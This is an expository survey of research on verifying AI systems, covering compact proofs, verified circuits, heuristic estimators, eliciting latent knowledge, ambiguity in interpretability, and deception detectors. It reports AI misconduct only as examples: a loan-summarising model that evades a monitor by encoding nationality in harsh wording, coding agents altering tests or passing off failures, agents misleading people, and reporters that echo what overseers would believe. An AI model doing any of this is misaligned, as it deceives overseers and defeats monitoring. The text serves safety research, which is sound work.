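Anyone who knew that the two neurons were copies of each other could have proved y = 0 in one line. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether understanding a trained network also shortens proofs about it.

The experiment used 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head, a component that sets how much each token influences the result. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

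The aim was to prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of a model of this kind. The second is a record of running that program on the model's weights. The number of arithmetic operations in that run is therefore a fair measure of the proof's length.

To write shorter proofs, the team first worked out how the models do the task. The attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, and the other parts hardly matter. They used this account to build 102 proof strategies. The table gives average results for four of them.

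| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | Running the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Separating the model into its main paths, then checking only simple inputs | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The full account of attending and copying | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simpler bounds | The same account, with parts bounded separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

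The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues proved that if a model is right on all the simple inputs built from a sequence's largest number, its last number and one other, it is right on the full sequence. The sub-cubic proofs skip this check and use worst-case values for anything they don't calculate. Their accuracy figures are guaranteed minimums, and the models are in fact almost always right.

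The difference between the last two rows comes from the same mistake as in the two-neuron example. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising f and g separately takes little compute, but it allows y to have different values in f and g. Gross and colleagues instead averaged g over z, moved that average into f, and minimised the remainder of g separately. If g depends mostly on y, the remainder is small. This change doubled the accuracy they could prove with about the same amount of compute.

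Across the strategies, proofs that used more understanding tended to be shorter. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models that fitted the explanation better. For example, some sub-cubic proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to, and they gave higher bounds for models where this was closer to the truth. Gross and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, but it suggests that such bounds could help check an interpretation without relying on anyone's opinion of it.

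A weak bound is harder to interpret, because a good explanation can also produce one. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. A simple approximation of the whole product had a small error. When the team approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof established nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, this will be a serious problem for language models, which have dozens of layers, while the models in this study had one. Nobody has shown how to get compact proofs for large trained networks, though no theorem rules them out.

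### Circuits that provably match the network

Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the network it comes from. Researchers usually check this on a sample of inputs. Their method places a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feeds both the same input. A verifier then determines whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a small region around each chosen input.

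The activations outside the circuit need some value while the circuit runs, and in this test they were all zero. A separate guarantee ensures that, on the chosen inputs, the circuit stays within the tolerance whatever values those activations take within the range they can reach.

The experiments used small image classifiers, standard in the verification field, for handwritten digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and an aircraft taxiing dataset. For each dataset, the team ran 100 searches that started with the whole network and deleted components one at a time. When the search tested each deletion on sampled images, 9.5% of the resulting circuits for the aircraft network matched it throughout the regions, compared with 46.5% for the object classifier, and the other two networks fell in between. When a verifier had to approve each deletion, all the resulting circuits matched. These circuits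 were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16 for the object classifier, but each search took between 3 and 50 minutes on average instead of less than a second.

These failures are stronger evidence against sampled circuits than the instability under paraphrasing in the previous section, because the circuits gave wrong outputs on inputs very close to the images the search had used.

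The guarantee is limited. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the most advanced models. Small regions also suit images better than text. Replacing a word makes the network's input jump, so a small region around a prompt would normally contain none of its paraphrases.

Their method also addresses a weakness of deleting components one at a time. In a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, for example, deleting either ReLU neuron alone changes the output, so the search keeps both, even though deleting the pair would change nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit has to satisfy both guarantees and the regions meet certain conditions. The search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be deleted, though a smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network. The proof is about outputs, so someone still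 has to interpret what the neurons in the circuit represent.

### Giving up certainty to reach larger networks

Proofs have to cover the worst case, which is often far from what happens. If a calculation contains 100 errors of size 0.01, they could add up to 1. But if the errors are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is typically about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case.

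In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) had already asked how to make such reasoning precise. Their rule is to treat two quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they are not. A heuristic estimator would apply this rule automatically. It would take a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it, return a best guess of the expression's value, and revise that guess when given a new argument.

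To apply the rule to the two-neuron network, let x be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Then a and b each have an average of ½ and a variance of 1/12. If they were independent, y would have an average of 0 and a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, so it would typically be about 0.4 away from 0. Someone then points out that a and b are equal, so their covariance is 1/12 and the corrected variance is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/12 = 0.

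The initial estimate was wrong, which is a risk of this approach. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic estimate can change when someone finds a new argument. The 2022 paper leaves open whether any estimator can accept the sound arguments without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

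#### Where the programme stands in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano, Neyman and Xu did this work, now concentrates on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes it, though the ARC researcher who wrote the piece speaks only for himself. The conjecture is that, for any type of network, some method that works from the weights can estimate average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs, when the two are compared over random networks of that type.

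The best evidence comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). Its method passes information through the network layer by layer, as interval arithmetic does, but carries averages, covariances and higher-order statistics instead of minimums and maximums. Covariance corrected the estimate for the two neurons.

They tested the method on multi-layer perceptrons with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as much computation to match the method's accuracy, and with four, 10 to 100 times as much. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

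The result for rare outputs matters more for safety. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. The new method's error stayed below 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than that. A developer would want such an estimate for a failure that occurs once in half a million inputs.

Unfortunately, all these networks had random weights, and Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for untrained networks, leaving trained ones as an open problem. Training links the parts of a network to one another, so the presumption of independence fails in the places that matter most. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest that also uses random networks and offers at least $100,000 in prizes in its later rounds.

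The hoped-for method would record structure as it forms during training and use those records to correct the estimator. The developer would then estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe and train the model to lower that estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that its author's colleagues don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of using structure this way.

Watching the training may be unavoidable. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond what the program does with its inputs. If so, methods that start from the finished weights of a deliberately scrambled network are limited in principle, though this doesn't imply that ordinary training scrambles a network.

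### The world model

Even a perfect proof about a network's outputs doesn't establish that they are harmless, since harm depends on the effects they have in the world. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues include a world model in their proposal for guaranteed safe AI. An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough.

Proponents reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as n grows. With ε = 0.001, it is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. The proof also doesn't supply the value of ε, which has to be established separately.

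Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an agent can adjust its plan as events unfold, while a proof has to cover every relevant future in advance. Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can check them.

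People are especially hard to model. The proposal is to list a set of things a person might do and prove safety for all of them. A wider set is less likely to leave out what the person actually does, but makes the proof harder to find, as wide intervals did for the two neurons. The paper also notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs could be correct and still not cover such an attack.

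### Why intent to deceive has no accepted formula

A proof also needs a formula that defines what it should rule out. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Working out which advice is harmful would take a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network. They see similar difficulties with a rule that an AI system must never lie. A proof cannot replace the readout for properties like these, because the formula being proved includes the readout.

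Suppose a developer uses the toy probe from the first section, which scores activations as 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and flags anything above 1. Bound propagation shows that, on every input in the stated set, x₁ lies between 0 and 0.3, x₂ between 0 and 1, and x₃ between 0 and 0.4. The highest possible score is 0.6 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the developer has proved that the probe will never flag anything in the set. If the probe actually measures the length of an answer, the proof is still valid, but it is only about length.

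Adding more probes to the formula helps only if they measure the right thing, and the many directions that Boxo and colleagues found could all be merely correlated with it. Retraining a model until the proof succeeds could make matters worse, because this optimises the model for the formula. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute measure which tracks harm well in normal use may stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

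A better formula might build on the definition of strategic deception and require that the model's answers don't depend on what the listener seems to think. To state this in terms of activations, researchers would have to know which activations represent the listener's beliefs, and Smith and colleagues doubt that there is always a fact of the matter about such claims for current models. The formula would also forbid a teacher from correcting a pupil's particular mistake.

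A formula about a system's outputs could forbid false statements without referring to its activations. But honest mistakes would violate it, and it would still allow misleading answers made entirely of true statements.

Another option, which Dalrymple and colleagues list, is to use a second trained network to represent a concept that nobody can write down, such as deception. A proof could then establish that the model never produces anything the second network classifies as deceptive. Somebody would still have to measure how often the second network is wrong, which again requires reliably labelled cases.

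There is not yet a good formula for intent to deceive, although no known theorem rules one out. A person judging a certificate should therefore examine the formula before the proof. Checking the proof is easier, since a few hundred lines of code can do it even if a computer took months to find the proof.

### Narrower properties for narrower uses

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply that many useful properties can be defined without referring to beliefs or intentions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. If an AI system translates software from one programming language to another, a proof can show that the new program does the same thing as the old one, however the system produced it.

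They also recommend specifying how the whole system should behave when correct behaviour is hard to define for its parts. There is no formula for correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can write one for keeping a car a safe distance from the objects around it. A proof that the car keeps this distance still needs assumptions about how often the camera misses something.

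These replies are convincing for the uses they describe. A provably restricted DNA synthesiser is valuable regardless of the intentions of the AI system sending it orders, although the restriction covers only the pathogens on its list.

The coding tasks from the first section allow something similar. The developer could have the testing program send its results directly to the overseers and prove that the model cannot alter them. The overseers would then know, without reading the model's activations, that it could not pass off a failed test as a success, though it could still lie about why the test failed.

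## Checking that the evidence allows only one interpretation

When nobody can write a formula for the property that matters, a developer must go back to interpreting the model's internal states. A readout can pass every available test and still be wrong, because a different interpretation would have passed them too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a neural network is identifiable if the evidence allows only that explanation.

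### Two reporters with the same score

The best-known example is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano and colleagues set out in 2021. Latent knowledge here means facts that a network has worked out to make its predictions but which the predictions don't show. In their example from the first section, a network predicts what a camera in a vault will show, and a reporter attached to that network answers questions about the diamond inside.

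Suppose the network tracks what is at every position in the room. People think about the diamond's location more coarsely, as in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The direct translator searches the network's record of the room for the diamond and reports which of these places it is in. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe from the video and the vault's planned actions, without using that record.

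The table gives their answers to the question "Is the diamond on its pedestal?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | What people answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a crude paper copy | An obvious copy | No | No | No |
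| A thief leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only for the perfect fake, which a careful developer leaves out of the training set because people can't label it correctly. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training.

The question in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", whether a diamond is gone, is deliberately easy. Everybody understands what it means for a diamond to be gone, whereas intent to deceive is hard even to define. Yet even for the diamond, the evidence allows more than one interpretation.

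### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The situation must be plausible but can be unlikely, because the aim is a method that works in the worst case. They usually assume that both the neural network and the people reason with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. Real neural networks are surely messier, but they argue that a method meant to work for every network shouldn't fail on a simple one.

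One remedy is to get the labels from the person who did the tampering. A trusted operator runs the vault and tries to fool a colleague who watches the video. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. The colleague checks three others, finds no tampering and wrongly concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows what really happened, so the developer can correctly label a case that fooled an observer, and a reporter that imitates the observer scores lower.

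The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. It does as well as the direct translator on every case the operator can devise. It fails when the AI system uses a trick that depends on facts nobody knows, such as an undiscovered physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory. No operator could deliberately produce training examples of such a trick.

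The builder can respond by having AI assistants teach people the missing facts. The breaker then points out that this might take far more computation than training the original network. This counts as a counterexample only because Christiano and colleagues want a solution that adds little to the cost of training, so it should worry a developer with a large safety budget somewhat less.

Another kind of remedy doesn't change the labels but gives the direct translator an advantage in some other way. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals with their counterexamples. One prize went to Sam Marks for suggesting that the reporter should be continuous, meaning that its answers shouldn't change much when the world changes only a little.

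It might help to penalise reporters during training if they give very different answers when the network's activations are nearly the same. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so the direct translator reports the theft both times. The human simulator reports the theft on the first nine attempts but reports that the diamond is safe on the tenth, because a person watching the video would no longer see the screen move.

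This fails if similar activations can represent very different worlds. Suppose the network stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" into "the diamond is in the vault" changes the sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning. The direct translator then has to give very different answers for similar activations, so the penalty may favour the human simulator.

The counterexamples show that each method could fail in circumstances nobody has ruled out, but not that such circumstances are common or that every method must fail. Christiano and colleagues describe a worst-case problem that is unsolved, but they don't prove that it can't be solved. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The only limit in principle is the narrow one from the first section, which applies to choosing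 a reporter purely by its score.

### Every explanation of a very small network

The two reporters are hypothetical, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for the same kind of ambiguity in real networks small enough to search exhaustively (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). Their main example is XOR, or "exclusive or", which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

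Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right one is, then outputs 1 if either is true.

| Inputs | OR | AND | Only left | Only right | Output of both algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
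| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can't tell from a network's behaviour which of the algorithms it uses, because they all produce the same outputs. Their intermediate values differ, so one would expect to identify the algorithm by examining the network's internal states.

The evidence may allow more than one interpretation. For example, a network could run two XOR algorithms side by side, one of them built from OR and AND, and average their results, counting anything above 0.25 as 1. If we delete either half, the network still produces 0.5 when the answer should be 1 and 0 when it should be 0, so the remaining half computes XOR correctly by itself. One inspector could present the OR/AND half as the circuit for XOR, another could present the other half, and both circuits would match the full network on every input.

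Even a single neuron can be ambiguous. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. An inspector who treats everything above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes OR, while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it computes AND. The rest of the circuit rules out some interpretations, but it can leave several.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then listed every way of assigning logic gates to the neurons that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

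Starting from the algorithms, they took two candidates and looked for neurons that could represent each one's intermediate values. To test a match, they swapped activations between inputs and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 successful matches between them. The study therefore found four kinds of non-uniqueness:

- Several circuits reproduce the same behaviour.
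- One circuit has several consistent interpretations.
- Several algorithms pass the swapping test in the same network.
- One algorithm passes it in several subspaces, meaning different parts of the network's activations.

The team repeated the search on other small networks trained on simple logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the larger circuits. No network had exactly one such explanation. When the search started from algorithms instead, the median rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation.

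These counts somewhat overstate the problem for our purposes. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but many safety decisions don't depend on which neurons run the algorithm. They also found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute several gates at once, at least up to four. Language models do many things at once, so they may allow fewer alternative explanations than a network that only computes XOR.

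But the ambiguity remained in the one larger network the researchers tried, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be combined with each of those, so the whole network has at least 3,209. The study shows that passing the usual tests doesn't establish that an explanation is the only one. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments either. The study doesn't prove that explanations of language models are ambiguous, and nobody can search a model of that kind exhaustively.

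### Why a flexible enough map fits any algorithm

The swapping test is stricter than comparing outputs because it checks the intermediate steps. Researchers report the result as interchange intervention accuracy. Here is one swap for the XOR algorithm that uses OR and AND:

1. Run the algorithm on the inputs 1, 0. OR is 1, AND is 0 and the output is 1.
2. Run it on 1, 1, where AND is 1.
3. Go back to 1, 0 but use the value of AND from the other run. OR and AND are now both 1, so the algorithm outputs 0.
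4. Do the same in the network. Run it on 1, 0, replace the activations that supposedly represent AND with those from 1, 1, and let it finish.
5. Check whether the network also outputs 0.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

The inspector needs a map between the activations and the algorithm's variables to know which activations to replace. The simplest kind assigns each variable its own neurons. A linear map lets a variable be a weighted combination of many neurons, like the score of a linear probe. A non-linear map can be another neural network that transforms the activations into new numbers. The inspector swaps some of those numbers, then runs the map backwards to convert the result into activations.

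*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task perfectly fits any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, so the input can be identified from the activations. An unrestricted map can therefore act as a lookup table. When a test swaps values between two inputs, the map identifies both inputs, looks up what the algorithm would output, and supplies activations that make the network output the same thing.

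The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable (as they are for text), that every layer has some activations leading to each output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. These assumptions are fairly mild, though Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that some networks violate them. In principle, then, even a perfect score on the swapping test with unrestricted maps is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

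Their experiments show that the problem also arises with maps that people can train in practice. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of items and must output whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. With the most complex map, interchange intervention accuracy was over 80% on untrained networks with random weights, compared with 50% for guessing. Since a random network hasn't learned the algorithm, much of that accuracy must have come from the map.

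The same thing happened with Pythia, a family of language models. The models had to complete sentences like one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm, which tracks the order in which the names appear, could be matched perfectly to untrained models of every size. It could also be matched, though less accurately, to the two smallest models after full training, even though they still couldn't do the task.

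Not every algorithm fitted in practice. One that only copied the first item of the first pair stayed near 50% whatever map the team used, probably because even their largest map was too small to use the information. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but finding it can still be hard.

Restricting the test to linear maps would rule out the lookup table, but it would also miss anything the network stores non-linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some concepts that way. Allowing more complex maps recovers those concepts but risks fitting anything. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

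### Restricting the map

Researchers could still use simple maps, and the evidence partly supports this. The largest Pythia model in the study started to learn the names task after about 3,000 steps of training. A complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began. The linear map's score followed the model's own performance much more closely, as a score should if it measures something the model has learned.

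A developer can run an easy check by applying the same method to a copy of the network with random weights. If the score is just as high for the copy, it isn't evidence of what the trained network learned. Passing this check doesn't prove that the interpretation is right, though. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that they can learn part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear interpretation of their results but admit that they can't formally justify it.

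Researchers had already debated a similar problem with probes, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network never uses. Sutter and colleagues consider that debate unresolved and list several responses from it. One was the unsupervised probe that Burns and colleagues proposed for finding, without human labels, which statements a language model represents as true.

One way to look for truth in a model's activations without human labels, and so without teaching the probe people's mistakes, is to give the model many statements, each in a "true" and a "false" version, and search for a direction that scores them as probabilities of truth would. The two scores should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 1. Many properties besides truth also meet these conditions. Suppose a perfect fake has replaced a diamond. A probe for truth might give "the diamond is there"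 0.05 and "the diamond is not there" 0.95, while a probe for what people would believe might give 0.95 and 0.05. Both probes meet the conditions, so removing the labels doesn't settle whether the search has found the first kind of probe (a direct translator) or the second (a human simulator).

### Testing on new inputs and new interventions

A lookup table should fail on entries it doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues confirmed this by training a map on sentences with one set of names and finding that its interchange intervention accuracy was low on sentences with another set.

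This is a better reply than restricting the map, because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance how the network stores information. But what counts as new matters a lot. In the main experiments, the maps also scored high on examples held back from training, because those examples contained familiar names. If an explanation is supposed to hold for any name, it needs testing on unfamiliar names. A readout that is supposed to detect any kind of deception likewise needs testing on kinds that weren't used to build it. The same applies to interventions, so an inspector who fitted a map using swaps of one variable can test it on swaps of several at once.

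New inputs don't expose the vault's human simulator, though, because it has learned a general rule rather than memorising examples, and that rule works on every input people can label correctly.

### Treating equivalent explanations as one

Some of the competing explanations may be equivalent. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

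They can't check every possible network, so they estimate this from samples. They make variants of two networks by altering parts of each that don't contribute to the behaviour. If the two networks work in the same way, each one's activations should be no closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The resulting score, congruity, is 1 if the comparison can't distinguish the networks and 0 if it always can.

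Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on cases with known answers. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They built 100 transformers for each program, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between transformers that implemented the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On a version of the names task, it averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models and 0.13 between the families. These results agree with earlier studies of the circuits in those models.

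So internal evidence can distinguish some algorithms that behave almost identically, which is encouraging after the XOR results. But to use the method, researchers need to know which parts of a network don't matter, and that depends on a circuit search that may have several answers. They also have to restrict the maps between networks and interpretations. Sun and Toneva cite the theorem by Sutter and colleagues here, because if all maps were allowed, any circuit could count as implementing a trivial interpretation. Their method therefore doesn't resolve the dilemma, and it shows only whether two networks work alike, not how either one works.

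### Which ambiguity matters for a safety decision

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique as long as it helps people predict and control what the network does. That seems right for safety decisions, provided the developer says what the explanation is meant to help predict or control. Nobody needs to choose between the explanations that fit the evidence if they all agree about the cases and actions the decision depends on.

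A developer who only needs the XOR network to give the right output can ignore which algorithm it runs. The deception detector for coding tasks is similar. Boxo and colleagues found many directions that carry roughly the same signal. If two of them raise the same alarms on the stated tasks, with acceptable error rates, the developer can use either.

The possibility of a second interpretation starts to matter when a developer wants to remove a mechanism. In the network that averages two XOR algorithms, an inspector might find the OR/AND circuit, verify that it reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and delete it. The network would still compute XOR using the other algorithm. A developer who deletes a circuit for a dangerous ability could make the same mistake, so the claim "we found the mechanism and removed it" needs a test of the altered model.

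The most serious ambiguity is between what a system knows and what a person would believe, because the two differ when overseers have been fooled. For example, a readout meant to show whether a model believes its own progress report on a coding task might instead show whether an overseer would accept the report. These two readings agree whenever overseers can check the report correctly.

The developer can use the vault operator's method to tell whether a readout tracks what the model knows or what its overseers would believe. The developer could set up tasks in which a test fails but the log makes it look as if it passed, and make sure that the model has seen the failure. If the model then reports success, a readout of its knowledge should score the report as false, while a readout of what the overseers would believe should score it as true.

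This works for any deception that an engineer can stage. It provides no direct evidence about tricks that people can't devise or understand, the cases for which Christiano and colleagues wanted a reporter. A proposal that relies on the readout in such cases needs a separate argument that the readout will still match what the system knows when people would believe something else.

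## Measuring how often a deception detector is wrong

Staging a deception gives a developer one case with a known answer, but estimating how often a detector is wrong takes hundreds of such cases. Testers run the detector on examples labelled deceptive or honest, then calculate its false alarm rate and its detection rate, which is 100% minus the miss rate. Errors in the labels make both rates inaccurate.

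### Why the labels are in doubt

Smith and colleagues think the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors is labeling examples correctly. An example that looks like strategic deception may be a trained reflex, role-play or a sincere mistake, and they describe a case of each.

Smith and colleagues' example of a possible reflex is a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications, with a second copy of the model deciding on each loan from the summary. Training rewarded the summarising model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to write more critically about applicants of the other nationalities, which conveyed the information without the monitor detecting it. It may have been concealing the information on purpose, or it may only have learned to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith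 and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because the training task was so narrow. If they are right, a detector that does not flag these summaries is correct, but a tester who labelled them deceptive would record a miss.

The role-play example comes from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models say what they believe. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows about a certain incident, and the president asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, and between the spoken lines it described the agent's stiff posture and steady voice. MASK would label this answer dishonest because it contradicts the prompt. But a novelist whose character lies isn't trying to fool the reader, and Gemini seems to have treated the prompt as fiction too. When Smith and colleagues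 asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, an answer it rarely gave for prompts from real users.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. In another experiment, the researchers told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and it was very hard to get it to say anything else. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. The researchers conclude that the original prompt probably changed the model's belief about its own identity. In that case, "I am Qwen" is false but sincere, and it would be wrong to label it a lie.

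People can often work out what an animal believes from its behavior because they know roughly what it wants. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and a chatbot that can only talk takes no actions that people could compare with its words.

How much these doubts matter depends on what the detector is for. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that alarms help auditors decide where to look. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general can do that, even if some of its test labels were wrong. The strong hope is that detectors can support claims such as "with at least 95% probability, this model does not believe it has goal G". Testing a detector for that purpose requires reliable labels for what the model believes.

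### Five workarounds and what they leave unsolved

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem. One is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever it intends by them, since these are much easier to produce than strategic deception. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Telling FIBS*. They trained their detectors on statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, such as a tool's output, so the transcript itself provides the label. Anthropic collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. It got some of them by asking a model for a fact neutrally, then checking whether the model contradicted itself under pressure.

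This workaround doesn't settle the question of role-play, and both datasets use scenarios from MASK. The added pressure could also change the model's belief. A detector of false statements will also miss a model that misleads people with true statements.

A second way to label test cases is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to deceive the user, the label is clear. However, this method labels every unwritten deception as honest, so testers can't tell whether a detector catches deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words. Future models may be able to plan a deception without writing anything down.

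Researchers can also train a belief into a model and teach the model to deny it. This produces a model organism, a model deliberately given a known flaw. But this kind of training shapes what the model outputs and may not change what it believes. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They also point out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test set can only include lies that somebody already knows how to detect in at least one setting.

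A fourth option is to study deception that nobody set up, such as a coding agent altering a test to make it pass. Actions are better evidence of belief than words, but real incidents have more possible explanations than experiments do, and many may be reflexes. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that current models never deceived strategically in natural settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues report several high-profile incidents since then in which autonomous agents tried to mislead people. Researchers now have more cases to study, but they still have to establish why each one happened.

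The last workaround is to train the detector on simple deception and hope it generalises. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but they object that we couldn't confirm this without examples of the deception the detector is meant to catch, and that a developer needs confirmation before making large sacrifices in response to an alarm.

They don't think these difficulties are insurmountable, since researchers have identified strategic deception in some animals. The lack of labels is therefore a practical problem, unless there is no fact of the matter about what current models believe, in which case no label could be correct.

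### A probe trained on instructed dishonesty

Most recent work builds on a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes how to train such a probe:

1. Take a factual statement and insert it as the model's answer, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest.
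2. Record the activations at one layer for each token of the answer except the last five. "The blue whale is the" stops before the model can say "largest" or "smallest".
3. Train the probe to tell from these activations which instruction came first.

The answer is worded the same in both versions, so the probe can't rely on the wording. But the label only records which instruction the model received, and following an instruction to be dishonest may not be the same as trying to deceive someone.

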